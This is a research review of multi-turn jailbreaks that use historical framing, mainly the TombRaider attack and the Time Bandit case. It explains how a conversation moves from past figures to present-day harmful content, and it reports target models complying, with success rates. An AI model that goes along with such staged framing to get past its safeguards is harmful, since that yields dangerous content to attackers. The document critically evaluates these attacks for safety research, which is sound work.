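# Multi-turn jailbreaks that draw harmful knowledge out of language models through benign historical context

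## How a chat model learns, refuses and is attacked

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an AI chat model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks fit in a single message. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads over two or more turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), so no single message has to state the harmful aim. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the idea to Crescendo, an attack in which the attacker starts with seemingly harmless messages and adapts each new one to the model's answers.

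In one family of these attacks, the attacker asks about a past person, event or practice, gets an ordinary encyclopaedic answer, and moves question by question towards present-day content that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *TOMBRAIDER*, built such an attack and attributed its success to the historical text in models' training data, which inevitably contains details of dangerous and illegal acts that the conversation draws out. That explanation depends on how chat models learn, how they come to refuse, and what text they receive as input when they write a reply.

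### Pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. To generate text, the surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chat model produces all its output this way, including refusals.

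Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters θ, the numbers that fix its outputs, so as to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position t. The loss is low when the model gave that token a high probability. Take a sentence that begins "The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in". A model with no trace of the date in its parameters spreads its probability over many years and incurs a high loss; a model that puts most of the probability on 1648 does better. Nobody marked the date as something to learn. Training leaves it in the parameters because it helps prediction, and the procedure makes no distinction between the date of a treaty and the details of a crime.

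Most commercial developers do not publish what they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled web text and scientific PDFs. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training comes last and includes everything that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, so the first pretraining stage alone was about 130 times larger. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper gives 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion of post-training,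 a ratio of more than 200.

These ratios are only suggestive. Token counts do not measure how strongly a training stage shapes behaviour, and only part of post-training concerns refusal.

### Refusal training

After pretraining alone, a model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if writing an exam paper. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and, as part of that training, to decline harmful requests.

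The simplest method is supervised. Developers write or collect pairs of a prompt and a good response, and train the model to predict the response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the objective as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad D = D_{\text{general}} \cup D_{\text{safe}}.$$

This is the pretraining loss with two changes. It counts only the tokens of the response y, and the data D mixes ordinary instructions with harmful prompts paired with refusals. According to the paper, which cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

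Training with this formula raises the probability of refusal text after a certain kind of prompt, but the formula has no term for the knowledge the model has stored. A model could in principle learn to refuse and still keep all of that knowledge. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment, because changing the parameters for one purpose may well disturb them for another.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that the developers prefer and one that they reject, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In a recipe from *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model itself generates both answers. It samples three answers to each harmful prompt, with some randomness. If they include both a spontaneous refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the unsafe answer becomes the rejected one.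 This works only if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies when given the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself instead of on fixed pairs. A reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to safety training. Developers often combine methods. Post-training for Olmo 3's assistant models used supervised examples, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning, and refusal was one of many concerns.

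All of these methods teach by example, and the examples can be bad. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) searched Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, and found several samples that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. It also measured worse results after preference training on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and on XSTest, another safety test. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse in three ways: with supervised examples, examples that include a chain of reasoning for the safety decision, and preference pairs. The methods produced different internal computations behind the refusal. No method produced refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and letting developers correct the model's behaviour with small edits.

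Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. If short, blunt requests in the safety data nearly always come with refusals, the model may learn to refuse requests because they are short and blunt. To prevent this, the recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* adds harmless requests in the same form, keeping the sensitive wording where it still sounds natural. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) adds 200 prompts for the same purpose from XSTest, whose benign half consists of questions that look harmful but are not.

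### What the model has in view when it replies

A chat model seems to remember what the user told it a minute ago. In fact the model keeps no private memory between turns. The software feeds the whole conversation back in each time, and the model computes its next reply from that text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states this outright: the interface is stateless, and by default the programmer sends the full history with every request. The reply at turn t is a sample from

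$$P(\text{reply}_t \mid \text{system prompt},\ \text{all earlier turns},\ \text{new message}_t),$$

where the system prompt is a block of instructions that the application's developer places ahead of the conversation.

Suppose a user asks what the dome of the Pantheon in Rome is made of, and the model answers that Roman builders cast it in concrete with volcanic ash. The user then asks "How did they mix it?" and, after the model replies, "Could I do that in my garden?" Read alone, the last message doesn't make clear what "that" is. Almost all of its meaning comes from the earlier turns, including the model's own replies, which are now part of the input. This request is harmless, but a user can also spread a harmful one over several messages, so that no single message contains its full meaning.

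The earlier replies need not have come from the model. According to Anthropic's guide, programmers can insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote, which is useful for giving examples of a desired style. An attacker with this access can write both sides of the history, but one using an ordinary chat window has to get each reply from the model.

Conversations can outgrow the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn use, lists the remedies: cut the history, summarise it, or keep it in an outside store and retrieve the relevant parts. Google's *Manage application history* gives developers similar advice for Google's stateless interface. Anthropic is trialling conversation threads that its servers hold for a short time, so that a programmer sends only the new message. Anthropic,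 rather than the programmer, then stores the transcript, but the model still has no memory of its own.

Context window limits hardly matter for historical attacks. Ding and colleagues measured about 600 tokens per turn, so a five-turn conversation takes about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the models they attacked, has a context window of 128,000 tokens, so the whole conversation, including the harmless opening, is still available to the model when the last question arrives.

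Because the software samples from the distribution the model outputs, a refusal on one attempt does not guarantee a refusal on the next. An attacker who can try ten times has a better chance than one who can try only once, even if the wording never changes.

### Target, attacker and judge

Experiments on jailbreaks have three roles. The target is the model under attack, the attacker is the person or model that writes the messages, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. In the TombRaider experiments, GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages and people judged the replies.

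The attacker usually has black-box access. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a common test bench for multi-turn attacks, defines this strictly as seeing only the text of the replies, and not the parameters, token probabilities, system prompt or any safety filters. An attacker with white-box access can also use signals from inside the model. Black-box attacks deserve attention because any customer has the access they require.

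A single-turn attack is one message and one reply. A multi-turn attack is a loop, which Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of such attacks, set out formally. At turn t the attacker chooses a message in the light of the goal and everything said so far. The target replies, given that message and the conversation history. The judge then compares the output with the harmful goal T and gives a score $s_t$. The attack succeeds if

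$$s_t \ge \tau \quad \text{for some } t \le N,$$

where τ is the pass mark and N the turn budget, the largest number of turns the attacker may use. The judge in this scheme belongs to the experiment. A deployed chat service may have a monitor of its own, which can stop a conversation, and the review keeps the two apart because a monitor may see much less than the judge does, perhaps only the latest message.

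The judge may assess only the final reply or the whole conversation, and may return a yes-or-no answer or a graded score. In adaptive attacks, the attacker also uses the judge's results to decide whether to continue, rephrase or start again. All of this affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that the judge counts as successful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published rates directly because the studies behind them differ in their tasks, turn limits, judges, model versions and stopping rules.

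### The claim in three parts

Ding and colleagues describe their attack as exposing knowledge the model already has. That description contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The knowledge claim: the model holds harmful knowledge, which pretraining left in its parameters.
2. The refusal claim: refusal training blocks direct requests for that knowledge.
3. The conversation claim: a conversation that begins innocently can still reach it.

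A successful jailbreak is rather weak evidence that a model learned harmful knowledge in training. The model may have put its answer together from harmless general knowledge or from hints in the attacker's messages, or the answer may be wrong. Jailbreaks that use historical context add a further complication. As Ding and colleagues point out, old methods may no longer work, so the attacker has to push the model from the record of the past to something usable now. The resulting answer is partly the model's adaptation rather than pure recall. Better evidence comes from experiments that recover training text from models and from experiments that change what a model knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to one of the second kind, in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data. Attempts to remove knowledge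 from a finished model bear on the same question.

Testing the refusal claim requires a baseline in which the same version of the model is asked for the same content in one plain message. If the model answers that too, the conversation wasn't needed to get the content. Because replies are sampled and can vary, the single message and the conversation must be given the same number of attempts.

To test whether the danger lies in the sequence of turns, the useful experiments vary the earlier turns and keep the goal, the judge and the number of tries fixed. Zhang and colleagues and *SoK* both report controlled comparisons of multi-turn attacks. Tests of defences also help. If the danger does lie in the sequence, a filter that reads the whole conversation should catch more attacks than one that reads only the latest message.

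Most people who ask a chat model about the history of crime, war or poisons have legitimate reasons, and any remedy has to account for these users. They may be students, novelists or museum staff, or may have just watched a documentary. Any of them could ask how the Borgias got their reputation as poisoners, but the same question could also be the first message of an attack, and a filter that sees only that message cannot tell the difference. Refusing such questions would turn away legitimate users without making the model much safer, because the method of Ding and colleagues can also open with a novel, a painting or a formal debate.

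## What it means for a model to have memorised harmful knowledge

Researchers who study memorisation in language models usually say that a model has memorised a piece of its training text if it can reproduce it. Papers on jailbreaks often use the word more loosely, for any harmful content that a model produces. But a model can arrive at a harmful answer in at least four ways, and only two of them require it to have stored harmful knowledge during pretraining.

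Suppose a user asks how medieval scribes made black ink. The usual recipe combined oak galls, iron sulphate, gum arabic and water. A model might recall a passage, reproducing a sentence from a calligraphy manual word for word. It might instead have stored the fact without its wording, and name oak galls correctly because hundreds of differently worded pages list them as an ingredient. If the user wants a version for a modern steel nib, the model might combine its knowledge of the ink's acidity and of corrosion to give advice that no page in its training data contains. Or it might invent a precise, plausible ratio of galls to water that no scribe ever used.

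All four answers can look alike, but they call for different remedies. Deleting the manual from the training data prevents the model from recalling the sentence. It does much less to remove a fact that appears on hundreds of pages, and almost nothing to prevent the model from combining individually harmless facts in a new way. If the model invented the answer, there is no knowledge to remove, although a wrong answer can still hurt someone who follows it.

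### Extracting text from a model

Word-for-word recall has a precise test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if some prefix c of k tokens meets two conditions: c followed by s occurs in the training data D, and the model produces s when it receives c. The software must use greedy decoding, which means that it always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. For a string of m tokens, the conditions are

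$$c \,\Vert\, s \in D \quad\text{and}\quad s_i = \arg\max_v\, P_\theta(v \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

A string counts as extractable only if the model reproduces every token correctly. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

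Carlini and colleagues ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. They took sequences of up to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens (about 25 words), and counted a success if it produced those 50 exactly.

Larger models reproduced more text, with each tenfold increase in parameters raising the extractable share by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at guessing, so the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were similar in size but trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly runs of numbers and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of comparable size completed 40%. Most of that gap must come from GPT-Neo having seen the text in training.

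Repetition had a similar effect. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the Pile, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900. Longer prefixes also helped, with the largest model completing 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon, because some stored text comes out only when the prompt is long enough.

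The sample deliberately over-represents repeated text, so these percentages do not describe the Pile as a whole. In a random sample with prefixes of 950 tokens, the 6-billion-parameter model completed about 7% of sequences and the largest GPT-2 about 2%. The team concluded that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the larger model, which would be roughly 8 gigabytes of text.

Model size had the same effect in other model families, but the amount memorised varied widely. T5, which learns by filling gaps in a text, reproduced 3.5% of sequences that occurred 100 times in its data, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size reproduced 53.6%. Removing duplicates from a training set cut the rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for text with fewer than 35 copies, but did not help for text with more than about 100. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model, whose deduplicated training data overlapped with the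 Pile, reproduced less than the smallest GPT-Neo. The GPT-Neo results therefore do not give a memorisation rate for GPT-4o or Claude.

Later work loosened the definition of memorisation and divided it into types. According to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), Ippolito and colleagues found similar trends when they counted approximate matches as well as exact ones, and another team found that how much of a passage ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised was related to how often it appeared on the web. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) treats memorisation as several phenomena with different causes. This distinction is useful because a model can correctly complete a counting sequence or a common phrase without having stored that particular text, as GPT-2 did in the earlier experiment. The paper uses a 32-token version of the test on the Pythia models,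 which have up to 12 billion parameters and all saw their training data in the same order.

### From the historical record to the model's answer

Ding and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that historical text contains criminal or dangerous detail, but they don't measure how much. The claim is easy to believe, because trial reports, official inquiries, memoirs and old newspapers describe crimes at length, and historians of war and technology explain how weapons worked.

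The extraction results allow a rough guess at which parts of this record a model stores. Writers often retell famous crimes, but mostly in their own words, so training should strengthen the facts of the story more than any one wording. A technical detail from a court transcript may occur only once in the training data, and Carlini and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely memorised text that occurred only once. If the same is true of current chat models, they are most likely to have stored the widely known facts of a famous crime and least likely to have stored the obscure details someone would need to repeat it. This may be less true of the largest models, since Carlini and colleagues expected models far bigger than GPT-Neo to memorise many strings that occur only a few times.

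It is less clear that talking about history helps to draw out memorised material. The same model reproduced about twice as much text when given longer prefixes, but those prefixes were exact copies of the training text. An attacker in a chat window does not have the 450 tokens that preceded the passage, and Carlini and colleagues think an attack that needed even an exact 100-token prompt would probably fail in practice.

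The claim that a merely related conversation can cue recall is therefore an inference, though it has some support. A long exchange about one subject should make the vocabulary and facts of that subject more probable in the next reply. Carlini and colleagues also mention a report that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, produced memorised code mainly after long excerpts very similar to code in its training data, so an exact match was apparently unnecessary. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Gray Zone* that background text on the same topic as a harmful request generally raised the model's compliance more than background text on another topic, but their scores measured willingness to answer, not where the answer came from. A direct test would compare how much text a model reproduces after the true prefix, a paraphrase of it, a conversation on the same subject, and unrelated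 text of equal length.

### What the TombRaider results can support

The conclusion of the TombRaider paper describes the harmful knowledge as "memorised during pretraining". In the evaluation, two annotators, both researchers on the project, marked each output as harmful or not harmful. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.85), so they applied the label consistently. But Ding and colleagues did not compare any output with training text, and they report no check that anything the models described would work. The closest thing to such a check is a step in the attack itself, in which a model decides whether the target's latest reply makes historical and artistic sense, and a well-written invention could easily pass it.

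Several of the study's twelve categories of harm have little to do with stored knowledge. Hate speech and pornography are kinds of writing, and a model can produce them without having memorised any secret facts. The health category is defined to include "unverified or incorrect" medical recommendations, so an invented answer counts as a successful jailbreak.

The paper has one set of figures on invented content, usually called hallucination, from a side experiment. The team removed the phrases that tied each question to the target model's previous answers, then recorded refusals and hallucinations. Hallucination rates ranged from 12.9% for Llama 3.2 to 87.6% for Qwen2.5. These figures are hard to use because the paper does not define a hallucination or give a hallucination rate for the unaltered attack. For five of the six models, the refusal and hallucination rates also add up to more than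 100% (57.9% and 63.0% for GPT-4o), so either some replies counted as both or the two rates have different denominators.

The sample conversation in the appendix, about the 1930s American bank robber John Dillinger, is more informative. ChatGPT attributes his success to charm, planning and the weak security of small banks, then compares the banks of his day with modern ones that have cameras and silent alarms. Someone could write all of this from a popular biography and some general knowledge about banks. ChatGPT appears to be combining stored facts in a new way, and nothing in the part the paper prints requires recall from a dangerous document.

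Ding and colleagues may simply mean "learned" when they write "memorised". Elsewhere they distinguish their attack from privacy breaches, which they attribute to "memorization-based attacks". In the looser sense, their claim is much more plausible, since no model could discuss Dillinger without having learned about him. But in that sense the claim doesn't establish whether the harmful part of an answer was in the training data or the model put it together during the conversation.

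### Searching the training text

No single test separates the four cases, but three tests together could. The first would search the training data for the answer, the second would check the answer's accuracy, and the third would put the same question to a comparable model that was not trained on the relevant documents, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2. Models trained on filtered data could serve as the comparison. The table gives the expected results.

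| Origin of the answer | Search of the training text | Check of accuracy | Model without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled passage | Long exact match | As accurate as the source | Cannot reproduce the wording |
| Stored fact | The fact appears, often in other words | Usually right | Usually fails |
| New combination | Separate matches for the parts | May be right or wrong | May succeed if it has the parts |
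| Invention | No source for the claim | Usually wrong | May invent something too |

Searching a model's training data requires a public corpus, which the Allen Institute's OLMo models have and the six models that Ding and colleagues attacked do not. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds every long stretch of an OLMo model's response that also occurs in its training data, including the post-training data. The tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Passages that begin the same way are next to each other in the index, so the tool can find the longest match for any point in the response without reading trillions of tokens. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones and shows the user the source documents. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

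A long match between a model's output and its training data is good evidence of recall, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. In passages of more than about 15 tokens, the changed names broke the text into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer came first in the results. Matching would also miss a fact that a model had stored and reworded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of models, adds that matches can show that parts of an output occur in the training data, but not how the model combined them.

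*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked for memorisation in a harmless domain, moral reasoning. It used OLMoTrace to search a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's responses to moral questions in several languages for text copied from the training data, and found little in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its final decisions. The model seems to have composed most of its answers, although reworded memorised text would also produce few matches.

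Das, Jain and Chadha (2025), in *TRACEALIGN*, took the search method to jailbroken answers. They wrote 5,200 adversarial prompts in areas such as weapons, fraud and cybercrime, some of which pose as historical study. Their index covers a curated collection of unsafe documents. When a run of tokens in an answer occurs in that collection, but no more than three times, they treat it as probably memorised and give it the score

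$$\text{BCI}(s) = -\sum_{j} \log P_{\text{train}}(t_j),$$

where $P_{\text{train}}(t_j)$ is the frequency of token $t_j$ in the pretraining corpus. Long runs of rare words get high scores.

Das and colleagues believe that unsafe outputs often come from memorised text, and their results with a filter give this some indirect support. The filter refuses any answer that contains a high-scoring match with the collection, and it reduced OLMo 2's share of unsafe answers from 41.8% to 14.6%. If the filter works as they describe, about two thirds of the unsafe answers shared some unusual wording with the collection.

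Shared wording is much weaker evidence of memorisation than extraction is. The match in the worked example is eight tokens long, whereas Carlini and colleagues required fifty, and two people describing the same procedure independently could easily have eight tokens in common. Counting copies only within the unsafe collection is also a problem, because a phrase that occurs once there may occur thousands of times in ordinary textbooks. The score depends only on how common the words are, so it is the same whether the model memorised the phrase or composed it.

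### Checking whether the answers are right

Accuracy is hard to check when the subject is dangerous, since few people have the expertise and nobody should try the instructions out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this with questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of accuracy lost:

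$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, leaving out refusals.

The original 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers, accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which the assistant answers forbidden questions. How often an attack got an answer had no clear relation to how often the answer was right.

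In one case a jailbroken model gave a convincing, detailed solution to an arithmetic problem about shipments, but its answer was 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. The model had solved a harmless version of the same problem correctly. So a jailbreak can get past a refusal without drawing out the model's full ability. Nikolić and colleagues did not test a historical attack, and mathematics tests reasoning more than stored facts. The biosecurity questions are closer to the knowledge at issue, but choosing one of four options is very different from writing out a procedure.

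In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked harmful answers directly. Their software splits an answer into steps, compares each step with web search results and checks whether the order makes sense. A language model then scores whether somebody could follow the whole answer successfully. They applied this to multi-step answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Of the 245 answers, 58 failed the new check, mostly because of false claims or faulty procedures. The failures were 26 of 51 in JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 in WildGuardMix, 15 of 68 in GPTFuzz and none of 77 in JailbreakQR.

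No independent experts confirmed these verdicts, and the method makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 harmful-looking answers that models had written with deliberate errors. It accepted 42.2% of them, while the five other automatic judges accepted between 57% and 96%. A small spot check also found that the method had passed some instructions that were too vague to be useful, which a model can write with hardly any stored knowledge.

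Even a reliable check that an answer is correct would not show whether the model recalled it or newly composed it. Nor does a wrong answer prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *HACK* (2025) studies cases in which models give false answers although they demonstrably know the right fact. It also describes earlier work on "snowballing", where one false statement leads a model into increasingly elaborate false explanations. Snowballing could well affect multi-turn jailbreaks, because the model builds on its own earlier replies.

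Das and colleagues searched for sources, and Wu and colleagues checked accuracy, but neither team did both on the same answers or followed a whole historical conversation. With an OLMo model, researchers could run the conversation, search the full training corpus for both the facts and the wording of the final answer, and ask specialists which claims are true. They would also have to exclude anything the attacker's own messages had supplied.

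## How questions about the past lead to present-day harm

Papers on jailbreaks use the phrase "historical context" in two senses. It can mean that the conversation is about the past, for instance about a person, an event or an old practice. It can also mean the conversation history, that is, the earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues write the history before turn t as

$$H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\},$$

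where $q_i$ is the attacker's i-th message and $r_i$ is the model's reply to it. Nothing in this definition refers to the past. A conversation about next year's phones has a history as soon as the model has answered once, while a single question about Roman roads has none.

TombRaider, the attack by Ding and colleagues, uses questions about the past and builds each one on the model's earlier answers. When the attack succeeds, the model may be more likely to discuss a crime because the crime is old, or it may be following the direction of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues write that early turns in multi-turn attacks can establish context, obtain related information, introduce a harmless framing or get the model into a cooperative state. Questions about history could serve any of these purposes, but so could questions about a novel or a chemistry lesson.

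Other attacks use only one kind of context. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) put single questions about the past to three models, with no earlier turns. Crescendo relies on a gradual conversation, which can be about an entirely modern subject. In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues collect conversations in which an easily jailbroken model complied, then transfer them to a model that is harder to jailbreak. The target continues a conversation it took no part in. The transferred conversation is historical only in the sense that it consists of earlier turns, and the attacker needs some way to insert them.

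### How TombRaider works

The user supplies one keyword that names a kind of harm, and two copies of GPT-4o run the conversation. Ding and colleagues call one of them the Inspector. It turns the keyword into an opening question about famous people, events or works, and it checks that the target's replies make sense as history. The other, the Attacker, writes the follow-up questions, which ask for more detail and then bring the subject towards the present. For round n, the paper gives

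$$h_n = I(k, H_{n-1}), \qquad p_n = A(h_n), \qquad r_n = T(p_n).$$

The Inspector I combines the keyword k with the history so far to produce a historical framing $h_n$. The Attacker A turns that framing into the message $p_n$, and the target T replies with $r_n$. The loop stops when a reply is harmful or the conversation reaches the turn budget, which was five rounds in the experiments. The last formula leaves out the earlier turns, although the target receives them.

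A harmless keyword, such as beekeeping, makes the sequence easier to follow. The user first asks for famous beekeepers of the past, and the target lists several, including the monks of a medieval abbey. The user then asks how the monks managed their hives. The target explains that they kept bees in skeps, domed baskets of coiled straw, and that taking the honey often meant killing the colony. Next, the user asks how somebody could do the same today. A sensible answer would describe a modern hive with removable frames rather than a skep, and would probably add advice on protective clothing and disease. The target has now written a beginner's guide to modern beekeeping, although the user's first question was about history.

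The user doesn't need to know any history, because the target model supplies the examples. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses to explain how to rob a bank but readily discusses Herman Karl Lamm, a German-born robber, and why he succeeded.

The team first published the attack in January 2025 as *Indiana Jones* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They divided the work among three models in the same way but called them the Victim, the Suspect and the Checker. With weaker targets, they asked for the opening list several times and kept the entries the lists shared, to reduce invented names. They later replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-v3 for both agents and found it about as effective, though they give no figures.

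TombRaider has three modes. In the figures mode, the conversation follows a historical person. In the artistic mode, the model is asked to update an existing work, and in the debate mode, it defends a harmful position as an exercise. In the January version, a model chose the mode that best suited each keyword. The results tables pool all three modes, so they do not give a success rate for conversations about historical figures alone.

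### Why the conversation has to reach the present

A model's description of an old crime may not be dangerous, since the method may no longer work. Ding and colleagues criticise other studies for counting an answer as a success merely because the model did not refuse, or because the answer would have been harmful in the past. Their stated aim is to elicit content that could cause real harm today, so the Attacker keeps pushing towards modern materials and conditions.

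If the old method in the beekeeping example is obsolete, the useful part of the final answer, the removable frames, comes from the model's knowledge of modern beekeeping. The monks only provided a reason to discuss the subject. For an obsolete crime, the historical record may similarly supply the topic without supplying the dangerous knowledge. Some old practices are much less outdated. Many confidence tricks depend on greed and trust, which haven't changed, so an accurate account of one from 1900 might need little updating. Ding and colleagues treat historical text as a rich source of harmful knowledge, but they do not separate practices that still work from those a model would have to replace.

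Their published conversation about John Dillinger illustrates the first difficulty. In the third round, the Attacker sends ten questions comparing his time with ours, one of which already suggests organised crime and cybercrime as modern counterparts to his strategies. ChatGPT replies that traditional robberies have become much less feasible and that cybercrime has largely replaced them. It mentions phishing and hacking but does not explain how to do either. The conversation then ends with a declaration that the target has revealed the knowledge needed for bank robbery.

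This looks more like a failure by the team's own standard of present-day harm. The reply is mostly a list of reasons not to rob a bank, and the Attacker introduced the idea of turning to cybercrime. One printed example cannot represent the whole experiment, and researchers have good reason not to publish their most harmful outputs. Still, if the annotators accepted many replies like this one, the success rates overstate how much dangerous knowledge the attack obtained.

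Unlike TombRaider, which brings an old practice into the present, another historical attack from the same month deals with outdated knowledge by bringing modern technology into the past. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, describes this attack, called Time Bandit, in its warning *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The user sets a conversation in a particular period and gradually moves to forbidden topics without leaving that period. According to CERT/CC, messages that broke the historical setting triggered ChatGPT's safeguards. heise online's news report *ChatGPT* gives an example from the website BleepingComputer, whose editors got ChatGPT to write a malware guide for a mathematician in 1789 who had access to modern technology.

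CERT/CC reproduced the attack several times and found that it worked better with settings in the 1800s or 1900s. In these tests, ChatGPT removed the user's message for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. Evidently one safeguard flagged the request, but another component did not act on the flag. OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by the time the warning came out on 30 January 2025.

TombRaider hides the attacker's purpose at first and reveals more of it as the questions approach the present. The move to the present is therefore the most obvious point at which the model, or a monitor, could detect what the user wants. Ding and colleagues claim that TombRaider differs from most jailbreaks because it does not conceal the attacker's intent and simply draws out knowledge stored in the model. They contradict this when they write that the questions preserve a plausible user intent and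 "the guise of academic inquiry", and in the January version they described the figures mode as disguising harmful intent as historical research.

### Results on models from 2024

Ding and colleagues tested six models, all released in 2024. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded. The rates on the team's own keywords are plain averages over its twelve categories of harm, and the three-round average is calculated from the team's reported category figures. AdvBench is a widely used collection of harmful requests.

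| Target | Within three rounds | Within five rounds | With self-reminders | With in-context defence | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 98.9% | 63.4% | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.8% | 100% | 86.6% | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 23.6% | 100% | 62.3% | 65.2% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 | 76.3% | 94.1% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.3% | 100% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 91.9% |
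| Gemma 2 | 96.7% | 100% | 82.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% |

The rates varied by category. Llama 3.2 reached 100% in ten categories and fell short only on illegal activity, at 76.2%, and physical harm, at 53.3%. Its rate for physical harm was the same after three rounds of questions as after five. GPT-4o fell short of 100% only on health advice.

DeepSeek-v3 is the strangest case. Within three rounds its rates ranged from 0% to 53.4% depending on the category, and within five rounds every category had reached 100%. Ding and colleagues do not explain the jump. Part of it must come from having more chances, since any harmful reply in any round counts as a success. But chance alone would produce a much smaller increase. If each round had the same independent probability p of success, a rate of 23.6% after three rounds would imply

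$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.236 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.086, \qquad 1-(1-p)^5 \approx 0.36.$$

The model would then have complied in about 36% of attempts within five rounds, rather than in all of them. The later rounds were clearly more effective against DeepSeek-v3, but the reason is less clear, because the later questions are also more direct requests for usable content. The earlier turns may have made the model more likely to answer, or it might have answered the last question just as often if that question had come first. Sending the last question on its own, reworded to make sense without the others, would help separate the two explanations.

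The AdvBench results are somewhat lower. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in format, since TombRaider normally starts from a keyword and AdvBench consists of full sentences. The results are still useful because the team did not write the AdvBench requests itself.

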